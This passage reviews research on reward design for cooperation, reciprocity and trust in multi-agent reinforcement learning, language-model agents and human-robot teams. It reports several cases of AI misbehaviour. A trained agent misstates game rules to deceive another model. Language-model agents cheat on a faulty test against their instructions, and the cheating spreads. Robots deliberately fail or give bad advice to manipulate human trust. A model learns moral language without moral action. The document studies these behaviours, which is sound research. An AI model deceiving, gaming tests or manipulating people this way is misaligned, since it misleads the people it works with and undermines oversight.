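In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, Chelărescu (2021) tested what happens when incentives stop. He lowered the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1. With this lower reward, two ordinary learners stay where they are and earn 0. With two LIO agents, one learned to work the lever and the other to leave through the door. The agent at the door then stopped rewarding its partner, which kept going to the lever at a loss.

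Chelărescu measures exploitation as how much less an agent earns than it would have as an ordinary learner. By this measure, the agent at the lever was exploited, although it had at first gained from cooperating. During training, much like an investor in the trust game, it had adopted a behaviour that benefited it only if its partner continued to behave well. Its learning rule should eventually have moved it away from the lever, but an agent that has settled on one behaviour rarely tries the alternatives.

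With a reward of 1.1, the game is a severe test. The agent at the lever loses 1, so both agents gain only if the payment is between 1 and 1.1. With the original reward of 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would benefit both. But the original game would have hidden the problem, because ordinary learners there both walk to the closed door and lose 1, which is no better than being at the lever unpaid.

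Chelărescu then let agents reject payments, with the sender still bearing the cost. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents stayed where they were. Rejection is an odd remedy because an agent whose partner has stopped paying has no payments to reject. The agent needs to stop working instead, as a tit-for-tat player would.

In Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river and ended with a return of about 100, while the other collected apples, paid the cleaner and ended at about −60. Ordinary learners earned about 5 each, so the pair did better in total, but the payer would have done better without the ability to pay. Whenever the payer tried to reduce its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

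The weight α on the cost of paying may explain the payer's loss. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) ran LIO as a comparison in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* and set α to 0.001, a value they attribute to the original work. At that weight, a payer that gives away 100 points counts the cost as only 0.1 when it adjusts its payments. Chelărescu kept the original settings, so his payer probably had very little incentive to pay less.

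### Thanking and rejecting

Phan and colleagues designed Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), a different way for agents to reward each other, in which the recipient can respond. After every step of the game, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value *x*, normally 1, in two phases.

In the request phase, each agent checks whether its situation has stayed the same or improved:

$$r + \gamma V(\text{next situation}) - V(\text{current situation}) \ge 0$$

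Here *r* is the agent's extrinsic reward and V is its own estimate of its future return. If the condition holds, the agent sends every neighbour a token as thanks.

In the response phase, each neighbour repeats the check with the token added to its own reward. If the result is at least zero, it accepts and sends back +*x*. Otherwise, the token was too small to make up for its loss, and it sends back −*x*. Each agent then learns from

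$$r + \max(\text{requests received}) + \min(\text{responses received}).$$

Because the formula uses the minimum, one rejection outweighs any number of acceptances, so a majority can't outvote a single injured neighbour.

The table shows how this works for two players in Coins when all estimates of future return are zero, as they roughly are at the start of training.

| What player A does | A's extrinsic reward | B's extrinsic reward | B's response to A | A learns from | B learns from |
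|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes nothing | 0 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes its own coin | 1 | 0 | +1 | 3 | 2 |
| Takes B's coin | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Without tokens, A gains 1 by taking either coin. With tokens, A still gains 1 by taking its own coin but loses 2 by taking B's, because B rejects A's token and sends no thanks of its own.

The size of the token matters. At *x* = 0.25, A would learn from a reward of 0.75 if it took B's coin and 0.5 if it took nothing, so it would still do better by stealing. At *x* = 2, the token cancels B's loss, so B accepts it, and stealing leaves A only 1 worse off than taking nothing. The incentives also change during training, because V comes to include the tokens that an agent expects. For an agent that expects two tokens per step, a step without extrinsic reward would count as a decline, so the agent would stop sending thanks. The table therefore shows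 only the direction of the initial incentives.

#### Results

Phan and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, MATE and LIO both learned to cooperate, while gifting agents and naive learners ended in mutual defection. In Coins with two or four players, MATE produced the highest group reward, and its agents took the largest share of coins in their own colour. LIO came second in group reward with four players. In the two-player game, one LIO agent seems to have collected most of the coins while rewarding the other for staying out of the way.

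Six agents in Harvest did about equally well with MATE, LIO, gifting or ordinary learning. With twelve agents there was more competition for apples, and only the groups trained with MATE kept doing well. The other groups improved at first, then became more aggressive and less productive. A version of MATE that compared each reward with the agent's past average, and so ignored the future, did worse than ordinary learning.

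Phan and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent stops following the protocol. In four-player Coins, the group's reward fell but stayed above that of naive learners, even when the agent took no part in the exchange. In Harvest, the group's reward did not fall, perhaps because agents there exchange tokens only with others in view. However, the results cover only the group as a whole, so they do not show whether the agent gained by breaking the protocol. A self-interested owner would need to know this to decide whether to install it.

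The token values had roughly the effects the example suggests. In four-player Coins, only a value of 1 produced a high group reward. Agents behaved more like naive learners with smaller tokens, and with larger ones a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away and took the coins itself. In Harvest, values from 0.5 to 2 all worked, but at 4 most agents got more reward from thanking each other than from collecting apples.

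MATE is weak evidence that agents can do without a designed social reward. The agents do not learn when to send a token or how to answer one, because the protocol fixes both. The sender gives up no reward when it sends a token, so the exchange creates new reward. A group of *N* agents can gain up to 2*Nx* per step this way, none of which their owners can spend. MATE agents don't need to see what others do or earn, which is an advantage over Reciprocators, but the designer still decides how much the agents learn to value each other's approval. LIO is a better test because its agents learn how much reward to give each other. Its results show that selfish agents can learn to reward others for cooperating, but Chelărescu's show that the resulting exchanges may be unstable or unfair.

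### Trust as a state instead of a reward

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, keep the reward entirely selfish and use trust to control how an agent explores and acts. Their method, Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), gives each agent a trust score T between −1 and 1. After each step, the score changes by

$$\Delta T = \alpha s - \beta d + \gamma(\bar T - T).$$

The support signal *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how favourable the outcome was for the agent. The dissatisfaction signal *d*, which is never negative, measures harm or risk. T̄ is a smoothed record of past trust, so the last term pulls the score back towards its long-run level (γ here is a weight, not the discount factor). Unlike the scores in Trust-MARL or Coopetition-Gym, this score does not require judging whether a particular partner kept its word. The agent considers only its own outcomes, so it does not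 have to recognise other agents.

If its trust score has varied a lot recently, the agent raises its exploration rate ε by 10%, up to a maximum of 0.9. Otherwise, it lowers ε by 0.5%. The agent then follows what it has learned with probability 1 − ε if trust is above 0.5 and its situation is stable, and with probability ε if not. At ε = 0.1, an agent in a stable situation follows its learned behaviour 90% of the time if trust is above 0.5 and 10% of the time otherwise.

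#### The Tower

The main test is a game inspired by the film *The Platform*. Four agents live on the four floors of a tower, and a platform carrying four units of food descends from the top. Each agent may eat zero, one or two units, and its reward is the amount it eats, or −1 if it starves. After every round, the agents move to random floors.

If everyone takes two units when they can, the agents on the top two floors eat everything. Each agent still averages one unit per round, as it would if everyone took one, but it risks starving during a run of low floors. Taking one unit therefore helps the group, but an individual still gains by taking two. Because the floors change at random, the agents it deprives may never get a chance to respond.

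Chen and colleagues compared ETL with two simple table-based methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control. Neither reached stable cooperation, while ETL's success rate stayed above 90% almost from the first episode. In a second experiment, the researchers forced all agents to take two units for the first 200 episodes. The success rate was then close to zero but climbed back above 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

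The success rate starts high, which leaves little room for learning. This may be because the agents don't have to discover that moderation goes with trust. Chen wrote that link into the algorithm for the Tower in a master's thesis on an earlier version of the method, also called *In Trust We Survive* (2025). An agent eats one unit if its trust is above 0.5 and its hunger is below 80% of the fatal level. It eats two if its trust is below −0.3 or its hunger is above 80%, and explores otherwise. The thesis also defines success as the share of agents that choose to eat at most one unit, which is what the rule prescribes for a trusting agent.

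Trust rises quickly under these rules. In the Tower, *s* is the share of the food that remains when the platform arrives, and *d* is the amount by which hunger exceeds a threshold. If everyone eats one unit, agents on the lower three floors find three, two and one of the four units, so *s* averages 0.5. If nobody is very hungry and we ignore the influence of past trust, trust rises from 0 to 0.5 in about ten rounds with α at 0.1, the best value in the thesis.

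The support signal is also a poor measure of whether others behaved well. If the agent at the top takes two units, twice its share, the agent below still finds half the food, and its trust rises by 0.05 as long as it isn't hungry. In this game, the designer's choice of *s* and *d* defines trust as being well fed. Chen and colleagues avoid a hand-made reward but need hand-made signals, and choosing those signals for a new game still requires deciding what should count as good treatment.

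The recovery from forced greed is better evidence, because it shows that restraint, food and trust can reinforce each other until a group has left a bad state. In the thesis, groups recovered even after 2,000 greedy episodes, though more slowly. But the comparison with Q-learning and Monte Carlo doesn't show that trust was necessary, since neither had a built-in rule for moderation. A fairer comparison would use agents that have no trust score and always eat one unit unless they are close to starving. Four such agents would share the food perfectly.

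Chen and colleagues also compared ETL with a closer baseline, the same learner without trust, in a grid world where agents harvest shared resources. Over 30 runs, ETL agents had fewer conflicts and left more resources at the end of each game. The paper says individual returns were competitive, but its graphs for this game show only conflicts, resting tiles and leftover resources. Agents that simply harvested less would also leave more resources.

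#### Against tit-for-tat

Chen and colleagues entered ETL in a prisoner's dilemma tournament of 500-round games with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its opponents included tit-for-tat, fixed and random strategies, and two strategies that switch between cooperation and defection partway through. ETL had the highest success rate, defined as the share of games in which a strategy averaged more than 2.5 points per round, regardless of how far above 2.5 it scored.

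The average scores in the thesis are much closer. For the tournament without switching strategies, the text gives both tit-for-tat and the trust-based method 2.44 per round, but a table gives tit-for-tat only 2.07. The table's figure includes a score of 1.10 for tit-for-tat against the trust-based agent, where tit-for-tat supposedly cooperated 5% of the time while its opponent cooperated 97%. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, so these rates can't both be right. In the second tournament, tit-for-tat scored 2.97 in the same pairing. Replacing 1.10 with that score raises tit-for-tat's average to 2.44, which matches the text.

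With switching strategies included, the trust-based method averaged 2.49 and tit-for-tat 2.44. The trust-based agent did slightly better against an opponent that defected first and cooperated later, scoring 2.75 to tit-for-tat's 2.61. It did slightly worse against constant defection because its trust takes several rounds to fall. The trust score therefore works about as well as the simplest reciprocal rule, in a game where cooperation is a labelled move and tit-for-tat needs no training.

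### Favours the recipient cannot see

Payments and trust scores both depend on an agent noticing that it has done well or badly. But an agent can benefit from somebody else's action without learning of it. For example, a neighbour may leave a parking space free while you are out. Malenfant and Richards call such actions hidden gifts in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

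Their task has two agents, two doors and one key on a small grid. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. Opening its own door earns an agent 0.5, and if both doors are open, both agents receive another 1. The first agent therefore has to pick up the key, open its door and then drop the key so the other can use it. The second agent finds a key on the floor and can't tell whether the first agent has held it.

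The first agent no longer needs the key and gains 1 if the other agent uses it, so this is not a social dilemma, and any failure to share must have another cause. Malenfant and Richards describe it as a problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. Dropping the key is rewarded only later, and only if the other agent has already learned to find the key and open its door.

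#### Which methods failed

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods, including several designed to train cooperative teams. All the agents had networks with some memory. With every method, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with QMIX and three other methods that combine the agents' value estimates stopped dropping the key altogether. Agents trained with MAPPO learned to open their own doors but then almost always kept the key.

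Telling each agent its own last action helped, but telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not. Given their last action, agents trained by a basic policy-gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that led to higher returns, began to open both doors far more often than random agents. They could now connect the later reward with having dropped the key. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed with the same information.

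The order of past actions seems to matter more than how many of them agents see. Agents that saw their last eight actions did about as well as those that saw only one, but success fell almost to zero when the researchers shuffled the eight actions.

Agents never cooperated without the shared part of the reward. They still cooperated without the individual part, but much less than with both, probably because opening their own doors teaches them how to use the key.

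#### Correcting for a partner that is learning

Even the successful agents were unreliable, with success rates that varied widely. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the shared reward, which depends on the partner's policy, and that policy keeps changing. They add a term to each agent's learning update to account for the change. In the version they call self correction, the agent calculates it from its own policy alone:

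$$\text{added term} = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta J_c\big)\,\Psi, \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid o)]}$$

θ stands for the parameters of the agent's policy π, and J_c is the agent's expected return from the shared reward. The double gradient measures how the effect of changing the policy varies as the policy changes. Ψ scales the term according to how certain the agent is of its final action.

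The derivation is not fully rigorous. It treats the shared reward as a smooth function of the agents' policies, then replaces the partner's policy with the agent's own because both have the same best policy. That replacement makes sense only when the agents' roles are interchangeable. The agent must also be able to separate its individual reward from the shared one.

The experiments are more persuasive. Self correction gave steadier results than the other methods tested, including a version of the correction that used the partner's policy. Agents trained with LOLA, which also needs the partner's policy, reached similar success rates but were less stable. When only one of the two agents used self correction, results were still steadier, though the pair learned more slowly. When the researchers reversed the sign of the correction term, agents competed for the key and stopped dropping it, which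 suggests the term affects cooperation as well as stability.

#### Sharing berries

*Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) uses a related task that needs a larger exchange. Four agents share a world with four regions, each with its own kind of berry. An agent's reward at the end of the game grows exponentially with the number of different kinds it has collected, minus a small penalty for every step. Agents can leave berries at a central place for others to pick up. The idea comes from Manitokan, effigies where Indigenous peoples of the North American Plains left surplus goods for other travellers.

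Over 7,000 episodes, the agents learned to hoard their berries, dropping almost none. They mostly stayed in their own regions, although trading could have earned them more. Nguyen and colleagues used only PPO-type learners and did not test a solution. In the door-and-key task, learners of this type failed even when they knew their own last action, while the basic policy-gradient agents succeeded, so the choice of algorithm may explain part of the hoarding.

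#### Why a reward for returning help would miss these favours

In the door-and-key task, an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner dropped it. Even with an intrinsic reward for returning help, the agent would have no help to record or repay. A reputation system would have the same problem, because no neighbour could rate the partner well for an action that nobody saw. A score based on outcomes, like ETL's, could rise when the agent found the key, but it would rise just as much if the key had been there from the start.

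A reward for giving help can work even if the recipient doesn't observe the help, because the giver can observe its own action. Malenfant and Richards tested this with the agents that could see their last action. A single bonus of 1 for dropping the key after opening the door made them learn faster. A penalty for every step an agent held the key after opening its door had the opposite effect, and agents seemed to avoid the key. To set the bonus or the penalty, the researchers had to know in advance which action would help the other agent.

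## Reciprocity rewards for language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started with random behaviour and had to discover cooperation by trial and error. A large language model has already learned from text about promises, bargains and betrayals, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful. Researchers can fine-tune it by reinforcement learning in a social dilemma. The model reads a description of the game and writes its move, and the reward changes how likely it is to write similar moves later. Fine-tuning can strengthen or remove the cooperative habits a model already has.

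### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a small model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The model loses 3 points if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. They used this penalty both alone and added to the payoff. When added, it gives

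$$r = \text{payoff} - 3 \times [\text{you defect and your partner's last move was to cooperate}],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After a round in which the partner cooperated, the model therefore faces these rewards:

| | Partner cooperates now | Partner defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

If the partner has just cooperated, cooperating is better whatever the partner does next. After a defection, the original payoffs apply and defecting is better, so an agent that considers only the current round would play tit-for-tat after the first move. This protects the agent better than a fixed bonus for cooperating would. The penalty alone doesn't provide this protection, because an agent that ignores its payoff has no reason to retaliate. Neither version gets two agents out of mutual defection, because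 neither agent is betraying a cooperator and so the penalty doesn't apply.

Tennant and colleagues trained the model against tit-for-tat, another learner and opponents with fixed strategies. It learned to stop defecting against cooperators, and moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy it had learned earlier.

#### How far the behaviour carried over

Some of what the model learned carried over to four other two-player matrix games. But when the researchers removed the payoffs from the prompt, its choices were nearly random, and when they swapped the labels of the two actions, the learned behaviour broke down. The model seems to have learned, at least in part, which label to write in a certain kind of prompt, since a model that had learned not to betray a cooperator should have kept cooperating under the new label. *MoralReason* (2025) also criticises the test games as too similar to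 the training game to show that the behaviour generalises.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, applied the same kind of reward to larger models and tested them on 30 short stories about topics such as corruption and whistleblowing. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less harm, deception and selfishness. A 27-billion-parameter model improved from 0.048 to 0.035, but a 9-billion-parameter model got worse, from 0.050 to 0.072. With so few stories, neither change is strong evidence of a real effect. The larger model's accuracy on a standard test of ethical judgement fell from 78% to 66.5%.

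Singh also tried rewarding the model's moral reasoning, as scored by another language model, instead of its actions. At two billion parameters, the scores were almost constant, so they provided little signal for changing the model's actions, and it learned to use moral language without acting morally.

### Selfish fine-tuning and Trust-and-Split

Without a moral reward, fine-tuning tends to reduce a model's initial cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families to maximise their own payoffs while playing against copies of themselves. They labelled the moves in the prisoner's dilemma A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about the game. All the models initially scored above the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted towards mutual defection during training.

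They also designed Trust-and-Split, a negotiation game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one free-form message each, then simultaneously demand a number of coins. If the demands add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their demands. Both hands and both demands are then revealed, so each player finds out whether the other lied.

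The best joint strategy is for both players to be honest about their hands and let the one with the winning hand take all ten coins. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each player has the winning hand equally often, so both average 50 per round. If both always demand all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, so both average 27.5.

The player with the losing hand can gain 5 by demanding everything, but its partner then loses 50. If the game had no known last round, the threat of permanent greed would deter this at a discount factor of 5/27.5 (about 0.18) or higher. The agents became greedy even though they trained with a discount factor of 0.96.

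Selfishly trained agents usually told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins, so checking their messages for lies would not have shown that they were untrustworthy when dividing the coins.

### Opponent shaping in place of a trust reward

Piche and colleagues then kept the selfish payoffs and changed the learning rule. They adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that researchers had developed for small networks. An advantage is the amount by which a return exceeds what the agent normally gets. Let A be the agent's own advantage and B its partner's. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to A. Advantage Alignment uses

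$$A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k.$$

The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The second term favours actions that help the partner if the agent has done well, and actions that harm the partner if it has done badly. The weight β sets how strong this effect is. For example, suppose the agent's advantage was −2 in the previous round and 0 before that. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, an action that leaves its partner 3 worse off gets extra credit of 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8) = 2.43. An action that leaves the partner 3 better off loses the same amount.

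Advantage Alignment's rule resembles the reciprocal reward of Zhou and colleagues, but it counts the agent's own good and bad results, whoever caused them, whereas the Reciprocator's balance counts only the influence each agent had on the other. The rule comes from a model in which the partner chooses more rewarding actions more often.

The extra term can distort learning in much the same way as an intrinsic reward. Piche and colleagues found that when β was too large, agents could increase the term by making their own advantages negative, because negative past advantages multiplied by a negative effect on the partner give a positive number. The researchers therefore used the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy behaviour.

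#### Whether the trained agents resist exploitation

In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 per round against each other. Agents trained the same way but without the extra term averaged 1. Against a constant defector, the Advantage Alignment agents lost the first round and then defected too.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "greedy" agents learned from their own payoffs, and the "cooperative" agents learned from the sum of both players' payoffs. All the agents were versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

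| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy partner gained a small advantage over the Advantage Alignment agents, far smaller than its advantage over the cooperative agents. The Advantage Alignment agents took somewhat more than their share from cooperative partners. They reciprocate because it increases their own reward, so they have little reason to take less from a partner that cooperates unconditionally.

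Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit a fixed opponent, which is a harder test. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model given little time to reason, the new agent learned to misstate the rules, for instance by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model accepted this and gave up coins. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, a new agent trained the same way learned to cooperate, because nothing else it tried earned a higher reward.

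The trained agents resist exploitation in the games they trained on and against the kinds of learners tested, but training was less reliable. Two of eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text. The method also needs each partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards, and separate owners might not want to share them.

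*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) showed that a language model can shape a partner's learning to lead the partner to cooperate in some games and to exploit it in others, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Partners the agent has not met

An agent that trains only with its current self may learn habits that don't work with other agents. Piche and colleagues therefore had their agents play half of their training games against randomly chosen earlier versions of themselves. In a negotiation game without messages, these agents scored an average of 111. Without the earlier versions, the average was 83, which is close to the score when both agents are greedy. Even with earlier versions as opponents, agents trained without the Advantage Alignment term became greedy in every run.

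Training with a more varied pool of partners may do more to encourage cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents with both other learners and many simple fixed strategies, and they came to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any added social reward. Agents that trained with only one other learner ended in mutual defection. The varied pool taught agents to work out during a game what kind of partner they had. Adapting this quickly made them vulnerable to extortion, which the agents also learned to use against each other. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

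Other recent training does use unfamiliar partners but rewards something other than trustworthiness. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model was rewarded for its economic gains and kept its advantage against stronger counterparts it had never met. The score measured how much of the surplus it captured, so an agent that misled its partners could score just as well. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Yu and Li (2026) rewarded models for reading and influencing other players in games with hidden roles. People rated the trained models as more persuasive, but that isn't evidence of trustworthiness in games that involve concealment.

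### Choosing "cooperate" and keeping faith

In an open-ended task, no action is labelled "cooperate", so a language-model agent has to work out what it has promised, explicitly or implicitly, and which actions would break that promise.

Piche and colleagues also gave an untrained model written instructions to play tit-for-tat, which allows a direct comparison. The model behaved much as instructed in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule is trivial to apply. But it did not cooperate reliably in the two negotiation games, where the instructions had to define what counted as cooperating and defecting.

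Results for models without such training are also mixed. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral context, and they often stopped behaving morally when doing so lowered their payoff. According to *SODE* (2026), models trained to follow instructions hardly changed their behaviour after a betrayal, while models trained to reason adapted moderately.

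In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a more open setting, where players negotiated privately while racing to complete secret objectives. The language-model agents were significantly more reliable partners than the human players. They may also be easier to take advantage of, because they accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people.

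The way a model's training data describes people also affects how much the model trusts them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of one model on invented documents that described users of AI assistants as either helpful to others or exploitative. The copies then played the trust game, starting with $10. After seeing ten exchanges in which a person had returned little, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users sent that person $0.08. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return.

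The copy that had read about helpful users sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten, although ten are a stronger reason not to trust the partner. Making a model more trusting does not necessarily make it better at judging whom to trust. These effects came from reading, without any reward, so two models that receive the same reward for reciprocity may start with very different expectations of their partners.

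### When agents see each other's cheating

Reputation rewards depend on agents seeing and judging what others do, but seeing bad conduct can also spread it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found this in teams of language-model agents. The agents worked on programming tasks with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report the problem instead.

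Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted in a shared record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. The record may have shown agents both a method that worked and what the group would tolerate. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test every time.

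Vaid did not train the agents or reward them for being trusted, so the experiments cannot show how a reputation reward would change the result. They suggest that a bad rating may not stop bad conduct from spreading if the rating also shows others how it was done. The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest teammate posted one in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

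## Rewarding an agent for being trusted

A designer could also reward an agent directly for how much a partner trusts it. Researchers have studied this mainly with robots that work with people. Most of these robots plan with a mathematical model of the person instead of learning by trial and error, but the choice of reward affects their behaviour in much the same way.

### When trust helps a robot and when it hurts

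Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object. The team's score depends on the outcome:

| | Bottle (three of them) | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot succeeds** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Robot fails** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
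| **Person steps in** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is called the trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent can't see part of the situation and has to estimate it. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot maximises the team's score, which has no term for trust, so trust matters only because it affects how often the person steps in.

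The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 online participants. The more a person trusts the robot, the higher their estimate *b* of its chance of success. Letting the robot continue has an expected score of 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*) for the glass, which is positive only if *b* is above 0.75. The expected score for a bottle can't be negative. Even a distrustful person therefore tends to let the robot move the bottles, and each success raises trust. Including trust only slightly improved the model's predictions of when people step in, although it added parameters.

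The trust-POMDP robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass, in one test with 201 people who watched videos and another with 20 who worked with a real arm. The robot never failed in either test. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher in both. With the real arm, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the gain seems to come from reaching for the glass at the right time.

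The researchers then assumed that the robot drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try has an expected score of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the team does better if the person steps in. They also let the robot fail on purpose and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot that maximised the score tried the can first. If the person did not step in, it inferred that trust was high, deliberately failed with the bottles, and only then reached for the glass. A robot that maximised trust reached for the glass first, when trust was low and the person was most likely to step in.

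Over 10,000 simulated runs, the average score was −1.36 for the first robot and −1.65 for the second. The difference is small and comes from a simulation of an extreme case, but the reason for it applies more widely. Once a person trusts a robot more than its abilities justify, further trust makes the team worse off. The better-scoring robot was hardly honest either, since it pretended to be clumsy. It would not have needed to pretend if it could have told people how often it drops glasses, but it had no way to speak.

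### A bonus for actions that raise trust

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, a simulated robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to wear protective gear, which takes time. With the published weights, the penalty for wearing the gear is 61 points if there is a threat and 50 if there isn't, while the penalty for going without it is 110 points with a threat and 6 without one. Trust follows the Beta model described earlier, with failures counting twice as much as successes.

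The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to the trust score T. The study compares two models of what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on an earlier, less accurate estimate of the danger. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot advises.

A robot that expects reverse psychology can get the action it wants with probability T by recommending it, or with probability 1 − T by recommending the opposite. A trust level of 0.2 is therefore as useful to it as 0.8, and 0.5 is the least useful level. When its only reward was the mission's score, the robot deliberately gave bad advice to distrustful people. Near 0.5 it even preferred to lower trust, because a failure changes trust more than a success does. If both running totals are 50, for example, a success raises trust to 0.55 and a failure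 lowers it to 0.42. A robot that expected disuse did not manipulate people in this way.

To discourage the manipulation, the researchers added a bonus whenever trust rises:

$$R(k) = R_{\text{mission}}(k) + \lambda(k) \times [\text{trust rises at site } k], \qquad \lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

The bracket is 1 if trust rises and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is about 30 at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. The penalty for a wrong decision about the gear is 44 or 49 points, so the bonus is a strong incentive only early on. At the last site, the robot still manipulated distrustful people.

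The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions for a robot that scans accurately and expects reverse psychology. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What the person really does when not following advice | Mission reward only | With the trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 (final trust 0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| 0.33 | Uses own judgement | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
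| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 (0.60) | −801 (0.63) |
| 0.67 | Uses own judgement | −716 (0.60) | −698 (0.63) |

When starting trust was low and the person really did the opposite, the bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points, because manipulation works on such a person. When the person used their own judgement, the bonus raised the score by 46 points by protecting the team from the robot's mistaken assumption. In this case, modelling the person correctly helped more than the bonus did. A robot that correctly expected disuse scored −711 without the bonus and −713 with it.

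Trust in this simulation rises only when the robot's advice matches what the person finds at the site, so the "trust" bonus rewards accuracy. Real people's trust also depends on other things, and rewarding a robot for gaining it would encourage the robot to use those too.

### What people respond to

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) gave a similar bonus to a simulated drone that advised 45 people as they searched 100 houses. The bonus's weight was proportional to the square root of the number of houses left, so halfway through it was still 71% of its starting value. Every participant worked with the bonus, so the study cannot show whether it helped. One group's trust stayed low throughout. These people had expected less of automation before they began, which suggests that a robot's reward for trust depends partly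 on attitudes it did not create.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) later dropped both the bonus and the assumption of reverse psychology. In the study, 24 students completed three missions with different advisers. One adviser learned from each student's choices how they weighed health against time, and adopted those priorities. Students' trust in it averaged 0.65, compared with 0.42 for an adviser with fixed priorities, and their choices matched its advice at 36 of 40 sites, compared with 28. However, the performance of the student-adviser teams did not improve significantly.

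The researchers think students usually knew enough to decide for themselves. If so, the adaptive adviser gained trust largely by recommending what the students would have chosen anyway, and an agent rewarded for trust could learn to do the same. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) found that adapting had no benefit for trust when the adviser began with a good estimate of people's priorities from earlier data.

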